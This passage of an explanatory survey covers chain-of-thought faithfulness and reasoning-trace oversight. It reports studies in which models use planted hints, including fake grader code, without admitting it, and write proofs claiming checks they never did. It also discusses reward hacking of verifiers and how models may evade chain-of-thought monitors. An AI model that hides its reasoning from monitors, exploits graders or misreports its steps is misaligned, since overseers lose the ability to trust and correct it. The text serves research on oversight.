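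Rewording the traces made almost no difference to accuracy, so their phrasing doesn't seem to have carried useful hidden information. Filler dots didn't raise accuracy on any of the eight tests and slightly lowered it on some. But filler text did raise the scores of some models that Greenblatt tested in 2026.

Larger models often relied less on their traces. On seven of the eight tests, writing a trace changed the answer of a model with 13 billion weights more often than that of the 175-billion-weight model. In addition problems, where Lanham and colleagues could control the difficulty, reliance also fell as models grew, and it rose as the sums got longer. The likely reason is that a model that can already do a sum without written steps doesn't need them. A low reliance score may therefore mainly show that the model is good at the task, as the title of a later paper, *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness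 as Disguised Accuracy*, suggests.

A model may give the same answer after a reasoning step is deleted even if that step contributed to the original answer. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that networks contain several routes to the same conclusion, and that one can take over when researchers block another. Lanham and colleagues acknowledged that because they had no independent way to see a model's real reasoning, they couldn't say how much weight each test deserves.

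### What separate contexts change

If a model can read a suggested answer while it writes each step, the suggestion can influence every one of them. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested whether breaking up the question would prevent this. They took the three methods whose accuracy they had compared and measured how faithful the traces were. Their tests adapted those of Turpin and Lanham and their colleagues:

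| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Score for sensitivity to cutting off the trace | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
| Change in accuracy when every example's answer is "A" | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |

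The written reasoning never mentioned the user's suggestion. Answering the subquestions in separate contexts reduced the damage from the suggestion by more than half, but also lowered accuracy on unbiased questions by about four points. Some damage remained, probably because the suggestion was still in the prompts for splitting the question and choosing the final answer.

Using subquestions made the model more responsive to mistakes in its trace but didn't protect it from the user's suggestion. With all the subquestions in one context, the suggestion did more harm than with a chain of thought, and more than when the model saw worked examples and answered without writing any reasoning (a drop of 16.6 points). So writing out steps can make a model more likely to follow a bad suggestion, perhaps because each step adds another argument for the suggestion.

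A call that contains only one subquestion gives the model little chance to notice that an earlier answer was wrong, so an inserted mistake carries through to the final answer. This greater sensitivity to mistakes makes the trace a better record of what produced the final answer, but it also makes an early error more likely to make that answer wrong. In some runs, the answers to subquestions supported more than one option, and the model chose between them without saying why. The study covered one model and four sets of questions, so the size of the trade-off may differ for other models and questions.

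### Reasoning models and planted hints

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested whether models trained to reason at length give fuller accounts of how they reach their answers. They inserted hints into multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, and another was code, supposedly from the grading system, that accepted only A. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the trace mentioned that the model had used it.

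Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned its use of a hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, adds that the unfaithful traces tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a longer trace is not a sign of faithfulness. The Anthropic researchers also used reinforcement learning in settings that rewarded exploiting a hint. The models learned to exploit the hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

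Training for long reasoning seems to help. In another study that Barez and colleagues cite, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which didn't have this training. The result also depends heavily on the test, since R1's rate was 59% in this study and 39% in the other.

Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models with 7 billion to 685 billion weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The developer and training method predicted this rate better than size did. Models acknowledged 53.9% of user suggestions but only 35.5% of consistency hints, which exploit a model's tendency to stick with an earlier answer.

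Small differences between these rates mean little. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 traces gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For traces involving user suggestions, some classifiers agreed with each other hardly more often than chance.

It also matters whether a person reads these models' long traces or the shorter replies they then write for the user. Young's keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of replies. Young suggests that the models suppress this information. A simpler possibility is that short replies leave out most of what is in the trace, but a user who sees only the reply is misled either way.

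### Contradictions without a planted hint

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions, without artificial hints to mislead the model, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They used 4,834 pairs of questions about dates, places and similar facts, asking whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X. A model that answers "yes" to both or "no" to both contradicts itself.

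For example, the Ajay River is in India and the Salar de Arizaro is a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned about hemispheres and answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered "no" in 126 of 200. In one of those replies, it argued that "south of" has no meaning for places on different continents. Each argument sounds reasonable alone, but the second is inconsistent with using hemispheres to compare the same two places.

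Arcuschin and colleagues counted a model's answers to a pair of questions as unfaithful only if its accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched its general lean towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
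| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning | 0.04% |

These rates are far lower than those in the hint tests, but the two aren't directly comparable. The hint tests count only answers that a hidden influence has changed, while these rates are calculated over all pairs, most of which a model gets right.

The contradictions might also arise because rewording a question changes which facts a model recalls, in which case the written reasoning could still reflect how it reached each answer. In the typical model, about half of the unfaithful pairs differed only in the facts stated, such as two release dates for one film. In another 18%, the model used the same facts but switched its line of argument, which differences in recall can't explain. The researchers also found signs of the lean toward "yes" or "no" inside a model before it began to write.

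Models' solutions to problems from the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for undergraduates, were unfaithful in a different way. One problem asks for which n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" there were no solutions for n of 2 or more. The answer, n = 1, was right, but the written reasoning contained no such examination. In a new conversation, the same model recognised the step as invalid. Models trained to reason at length took such shortcuts less often.

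A reader who knows some mathematics can spot that gap. The contradictions about places are harder to catch because a user who asks only one of the two questions sees only one argument. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a trace is more useful for rejecting a bad answer than for confirming a good one.

### Omission and unfaithfulness

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete traces as unfaithful, since a trace is a short summary of a vast computation and has to leave things out. On three small models, the hint test labelled at least 80% of traces unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava ran two other tests on those traces. In the first, replacing the whole trace with three dots changed the answer in over 20% of cases in many settings. In the second, they trained a model to forget individual steps and then checked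 its answer. For one model, at least half of the traces that they could test this way contained a step that mattered to the answer.

They also sampled many traces for each question. If n traces follow the hint and c of them mention it, the chance that at least one of k traces mentions it is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 16 traces of which 4 mention the hint, the chance is 25% for one trace and 73% for four. For one model, the chance of seeing the professor's opinion mentioned reached almost 90% with 16 traces. More samples hardly helped when the hint was in metadata or a visual pattern.

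That result shows that the model can mention the professor, and that a single trace may omit the professor by chance. But if each trace has any chance of mentioning the professor, the probability that at least one does approaches 100% with enough samples, and a person overseeing a model usually reads only one trace.

Their strongest finding is that a hint can affect a model's answer through written reasoning that never mentions the hint. When the hint is a professor's opinion, it changes which arguments the model writes down, and those arguments then change the answer. In that sense the written reasoning does cause the answer, but it can still mislead readers, who would take it for an independent argument when the professor's opinion had shaped it.

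### The dispute over traces as explanations

Barez and colleagues argue that a trace alone doesn't explain why a model gave its answer. They say a faithful explanation must be sound, must have affected the answer, and must disclose all the relevant causes. The soundness requirement brings back correctness, which Jacovi and Goldberg's definition leaves out. The trace with the altered percentage would fail Barez and colleagues' standard even though the model's answer depended on it.

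Barez and colleagues doubt that traces are faithful mainly because of how transformers compute. Asked for 24 ÷ 3, a network may retrieve the result, use the fact that 24 is a multiple of 8, and carry out the division, all in parallel. A trace is sequential and usually describes only one of these processes. Much of the evidence for this account comes from small models. They also estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought treated traces as a way to interpret a model, including 16 of the 42 papers on medicine. They recommend keeping traces for communication while testing whether the steps affected the answer.

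METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes traces in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) as a tool that a model uses when a task needs memory or planning. On this view, traces should be most informative when the model can't do the task without them. The hints in Anthropic's test were so simple that a model could process them in a single pass, so it didn't need to write about them.

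METR gave three models mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, and included a clue to each answer. It wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One gave the answer as the number of characters in a line of Latin plus 4,002. A model that got any of these problems right had almost certainly used the clue.

Under a strict definition, a faithful trace must acknowledge the clue, and the models' traces often didn't, even when the clues were difficult. Under a relaxed definition, a trace only has to show every major step in working out the clue. Suppose the clue is 7 + 8 × 2. A trace that multiplies 8 by 2 and adds 7, but attributes the numbers to a dream, fails the strict test and passes the relaxed one. Among 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without writing out their reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed test.

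METR also gave OpenAI's o3 the problems and traces, but not the clues, and had it judge whether each model had used a clue. o3 recognised 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. It did almost as well on the simplest clues, where traces were often unfaithful. But the models normally ignored most clues, so METR used what it called a rather unnatural prompt to make them use the clues. That prompt may also have made them write about the clues more than they otherwise would.

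The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. METR's results don't show that a trace is a full explanation, and Barez and colleagues don't deny that traces contain useful evidence. Lanham and colleagues' results on addition problems also fit METR's view, since models relied on their traces most when the sums were hard for them. Arcuschin and colleagues note that the blogger nostalgebraist, who wrote *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, argues that other ways of explaining a model have similar problems with faithfulness and convey less.

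The hardest influences to detect are still those a model can act on without writing out any reasoning. A model comparing two job applicants could favour one because of a name, and it could write a sensible argument for either. The post *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes hidden information as nudging the choices a model makes as it reasons, so the trace contains no logical gap. It argues that such nudges can cause some harm but can't support complex scheming, which takes reasoning that a model has to write down. However, Greenblatt's tests with two-fact questions showed that newer models need to write down less.

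## Using reasoning traces for oversight

An overseer, who may be a person or another program, can check the steps in a model's reasoning trace, reward the model for good ones, or watch the trace for signs of misconduct, such as a plan to fake a test result. These uses need different things from the trace:

| Use | What the trace must provide | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Checking steps | Every step needed to reach the answer, in a form the checker can follow | A true account of how the model got there |
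| Rewarding good steps | Steps that someone can judge reliably, even once the model has trained to earn the reward | A measure of the final result |
| Watching for misconduct | Some sign of the misconduct whenever it happens | Complete or correct reasoning |

A mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author found it. Likewise, 288 − 75 − 150 = 63 passes a check even if the model copied 63 from an answer key. Checking the arithmetic is enough for a clinic that only wants to know how many masks it has left, but an overseer looking for cheating needs the trace to show that the model used the key.

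### The case for supervising process

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Ought, April 2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun argued for rewarding the steps a system takes. Under outcome supervision, a system gets feedback only on its final results, and training adjusts every part of it to improve them. Under process supervision, people divide the task into steps they understand and give feedback on each one.

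People already trust some results because of the process behind them. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, although nobody had launched anything very similar. Someone trying to find out whether iron supplements would help a particular person could check whether each study was a randomised trial and whether its participants resembled that person.

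Ought claimed that this approach works on tasks where results arrive too late or never, such as forecasts for several decades ahead, and that it gives a system no outcome measure to game. Both advantages depend on factored cognition working and on people being able to recognise a good step.

The main objection is that outcome-trained systems may perform better. Ought largely conceded this, writing that "you could almost always do better through end-to-end training" on any one measure. It added that systems trained as a whole had already outperformed structured ones in vision and language. It hoped that better process-based systems would reduce the pressure to switch to end-to-end training.

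### Right answers and right steps

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured two kinds of error on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. Final-answer error is the share of problems the model gets wrong. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems for which human raters found at least one wrong step in the trace. A program can easily catch a wrong answer, but a wrong step usually goes unnoticed when the answer is right.

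In one problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. A model wrote that "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day" and correctly gave 12 as the total for two days.

The most outcome-based system, a version of STaR, trained on its own traces that ended in the right answer. The most process-based system trained on GSM8K's human-written solutions. Each system sampled 96 solutions per problem, then picked one by a vote or with a verifier. An outcome verifier learns from whether each solution reached the right answer, while a process verifier, usually called a process reward model, learns from people's judgements of the steps. To collect these judgements, raters marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which yielded 9,856 step labels.

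| Trained on | Picks a solution by | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome verifier | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome verifier | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process verifier | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then the outcome verifier's scores | Outcome verifier | 12.7% | 3.4% |
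| Human solutions, then the process verifier's scores | Process verifier | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on final answers produced nearly as many right answers as training on human solutions, and needed only one to four tokens of human labelling per question instead of hundreds. But its solutions contained many more wrong steps. The trace error rates are uncertain because each was measured on 200 problems and the raters often disagreed. The 11.4% rate would be 4.8% if a mistake counted only when both raters saw it, and 18.0% if one rater seeing it were enough.

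Surprisingly, the outcome verifier agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model finds it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the final answer and compare it with the one given. They warn that this may not carry over to other tasks, because a wrong step in arithmetic rarely helps anyone reach the right answer, whereas manipulating users may well raise their satisfaction ratings.

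The instructions to raters also covered missing steps. A step counted as a major mistake if the solver would have to undo it to reach the correct solution. In the masks problem, 288 − 150 = 138 would therefore be a major mistake, even though the subtraction is correct, because it leaves out the first week. The raters had a reference solution for comparison, which makes such omissions much easier to notice.

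### Many more step labels

For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI collected about 800,000 labels for the steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The problems came from MATH, which is much harder than GSM8K, and the solutions came from a fine-tuned version of GPT-4. People labelled steps as positive, negative or neutral, and in most of the data they stopped at the first mistake.

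A verifier learns little from obviously wrong solutions, so the researchers mostly showed labellers "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which the current process verifier rated highly even though their final answers were wrong. The verifier had therefore scored at least one step wrongly in each. Over ten rounds, the researchers retrained the verifier on the new labels and used it to choose the next batch.

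The verifier gives each step a probability pᵢ of being correct, and the score for a solution is the probability that all of them are:

score = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ.

Suppose the three steps of the faulty mask solution score 0.99, 0.97 and 0.10. The solution's overall score is their product, about 0.10, while a correct solution with four steps at 0.95 each scores 0.81.

On 500 test problems, each with 1,860 sampled solutions, the process verifier picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the outcome verifier and 69.6% for a majority vote. On recent science and mathematics exams, which the model couldn't have seen in training, the figures were 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3%.

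The two verifiers had trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer comparison with small models. The large process verifier replaced the human labellers, and the small verifiers trained on identical solutions with either step labels or outcome labels. Step labels did better at every dataset size. Choosing convincing wrong answers to label made each label about 2.6 times as useful. Step labels probably did better because they locate the error, whereas an outcome label only marks a solution as wrong, which is little information when most solutions to a hard problem contain a mistake. The comparison also explains why Uesato and colleagues saw similar final-answer errors, since a small number of step labels does about as well as a large number of outcome labels.

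An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up by using a safer method. Lightman and colleagues described their result as a negative alignment tax, because the method they considered safer also scored higher. The result directly counters the objection that Ought had conceded, but it is limited in two ways. They used the verifier's scores only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Their labellers also knew the correct final answer to each problem, whereas Ought wanted process supervision for questions whose answers nobody knows.

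### Step feedback since then

The reasoning models that followed were trained mostly on outcomes. DeepSeek tried process verifiers, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for dropping them. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Checking whether a step is right is also hard, since models label steps unreliably and people label them slowly. And a model trained on a verifier's scores learns to exploit the verifier's mistakes, a danger that *VeriGate* (2026) also describes. DeepSeek still found process verifiers good at ranking finished answers.

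Work on mathematical proofs returned to judging the reasoning, because a proof has no final number to match. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had experts score proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor faults, or 0 for fundamentally flawed. They trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict its score. The verifier could have earned full reward by predicting the right score and inventing the faults, so a second verifier checked whether the faults were real.

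The model that wrote the proofs also had to criticise them. Its reward weighted the proof's score at 0.76 and the accuracy of the criticism at 0.24, so a model that wrote a worthless proof and correctly explained why would receive 0.24, while one that called the same proof perfect would receive nothing. In the last two rounds of training, automatic checks replaced the human scores. With extensive search, the model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human scored 90.

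Developers have also looked for cheaper step labels. One method, described in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), samples many continuations from a step and scores it by the fraction that reach the known answer. But a model may recover from a wrong step, which then gets a good score. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained a model to write a critique, label each step and predict whether the answer was right, and rewarded only the prediction. They tested it on ProcessBench, where a judge must find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or recognise that there is none:

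| Judge | Source of its training labels | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7 billion weights | Sampled continuations | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | Lightman and colleagues' human labels | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 72 billion | Sampled continuations and a stronger model | 78.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None for this task, only a prompt | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | None for this task, only a prompt | 79.4 |
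| Fan and colleagues' model, 4 billion | 3,200 solutions marked right or wrong | 85.2 |
| o1-mini | None for this task, only a prompt | 87.9 |

These judges differ in size and design, so the table can't show which labels are best. It does show that a general model with a suitable prompt can now check mathematical steps better than a dedicated verifier trained on human labels from 2023. Agents that use tools are harder to judge. Fan and colleagues' best model found the first error in an agent's run only 49.1% of the time, and *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) calls sampled continuations infeasible for long, complex tasks.

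### Monitorability

An overseer watching for misconduct doesn't need a full account of the model's reasoning, because a trace can leave out most of what happened inside the network and still contain a plan to cheat. Monitorability is how well an observer can use a model's trace to predict particular properties of its behaviour, such as whether it cheated. In METR's test with planted clues, a monitor could nearly always tell when a model had used a clue, even when the trace didn't acknowledge it.

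The argument is strongest for tasks that a model can't do without writing. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study led by Emmons, which found that models had difficulty evading monitors when a task was hard enough to require written reasoning. The 2025 paper also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate the traces of five models on difficult questions. Legibility (whether a person could follow the trace) averaged between 97% and 100%. Coverage (whether the trace contained all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer) averaged between 95% and 99%. These scores describe ordinary conditions, since the paper rated only traces that led to correct answers and the test gave the models no incentive to hide their reasoning.

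*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) made the wider case for monitoring reasoning traces. Its roughly 40 authors included many from competing AI companies. The paper distinguished a model's need to reason in text from its tendency to do so. The need comes from the transformer's fixed depth. The tendency can also reveal misconduct, but a model could lose it without becoming less capable. Even when a model needs to reason in text, only some of its reasoning is guaranteed to appear in the trace, so a dangerous action that takes little thought might leave no sign there.

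They called the opportunity fragile for several reasons:

- Reinforcement learning on final answers doesn't reward clear writing, so more of it could pull traces away from readable English.
- Developers may reward traces directly, for example for being short or inoffensive.
- Training the final reply to look good may affect the trace too, because the same weights write both.
- New architectures may reason in internal vectors instead of words.

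The second reason involves a conflict between two uses of a trace, because rewarding good steps puts pressure on the same text that a monitor reads. Training a model against a monitor can make its traces less informative, so OpenAI aims to avoid strong optimisation pressure on chains of thought. But Korbak and colleagues thought a developer might reasonably accept process supervision if it made a model much better aligned and only slightly harder to monitor.

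### Measurements up to late 2026

OpenAI published a set of tests in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes three types:

| Type of test | What the monitor has to find in the trace |
|---|---|
| Intervention | Evidence that a change to the input, such as an added hint, affected the model's behaviour |
| Process | Evidence of a valid route to a correct answer |
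| Outcome property | Signs of conduct that researchers have identified separately, such as cheating on an impossible coding task |

According to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), the main score multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor catches by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0. Longer traces generally score higher, and *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) accounts for this when comparing models.

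A monitor with a good score can still raise many false alarms. Suppose 10 runs in 10,000 involve misconduct. The monitor with a score of 0.72 would catch eight of them and also flag 999 runs without misconduct. Korbak and colleagues point out that this may be acceptable where it is easy to discard a flagged action and have the model try again. It would be much less practical if a person had to read every flagged trace.

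Early in 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote in their chains of thought, even when told that someone was monitoring them. But it later reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier models, in a model card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI concluded that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, though this finding came largely from tests that instructed the model to do so. Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break safety and security restrictions. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written the paper by Korbak and colleagues.

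The decline probably isn't limited to one model. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model reasons without a trace and how well it can control the trace it writes. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved reasoning without a trace, and reinforcement learning and model-generated training data could increase control over the trace. OpenAI called both measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor as they get more intelligent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reached a similar view. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

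Training may reverse some of this loss of monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes rewarding a model for traces that carry more information about its output, without using a monitor in training. This improved monitorability in all three models whose traces had become less informative. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose traces had not been degraded. However, a trace can be very informative about what a model will do without explaining why.

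### One long trace or many separate calls

A cascade gives an overseer a record of what each call received, which a single trace can't provide. Uesato and colleagues warned that a model's written reasoning may not match its internal reasoning, but they made an exception for strictly modular systems such as selection-inference. That exception covers only what passes between calls, since each call is as opaque as any other run of the model.

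| | One long trace | A cascade of separate calls |
|---|---|---|
| What the record establishes | What the model wrote, and in what order | What each call received and returned |
| What stays hidden | Which earlier text each step relied on, and any unwritten work | The work inside each call |
| How a reader finds a mistake | By reading through the trace | By following a doubtful answer back to the call that produced it |
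| What a reader can easily miss | A brief but important remark among thousands of words | An omission that no single call reveals |

Reading a long trace takes time. On a set of competition problems, DeepSeek-R1 generated an average of 8,793 tokens per problem and more than 18,000 on the hardest. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, the average is about 6,600 words, or nearly half an hour of reading. Another model usually monitors the traces, and people read only what it flags.

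A cascade is easier to read selectively. In the depth-4 tree of 121 questions, a reader can follow one doubtful claim from top to bottom by reading only five. Ought's programmers debugged their recipes this way. But to approve the whole answer, the reader has to check all 121 questions and whether the subquestions cover the original problem. If each call goes to a reasoning model, each question also comes with a long trace.

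Separate calls can also make answers worse. In Radhakrishnan and colleagues' work, a 2023 model lost some accuracy when it answered subquestions in separate contexts, though it also became less likely to follow a user's wrong suggestion. Newer models may lose more or less accuracy. When a task splits cleanly, as the Towers of Hanoi does, a cascade can do far better than one long trace.

Ought's concern also applies to cascades. Training all the calls together on the final score may produce better answers, but the text passed between them can stop meaning what it appears to mean. In the question about the frog's cells, the call that is supposed to estimate the frog's volume could learn to return whatever number makes the final division give the right answer.
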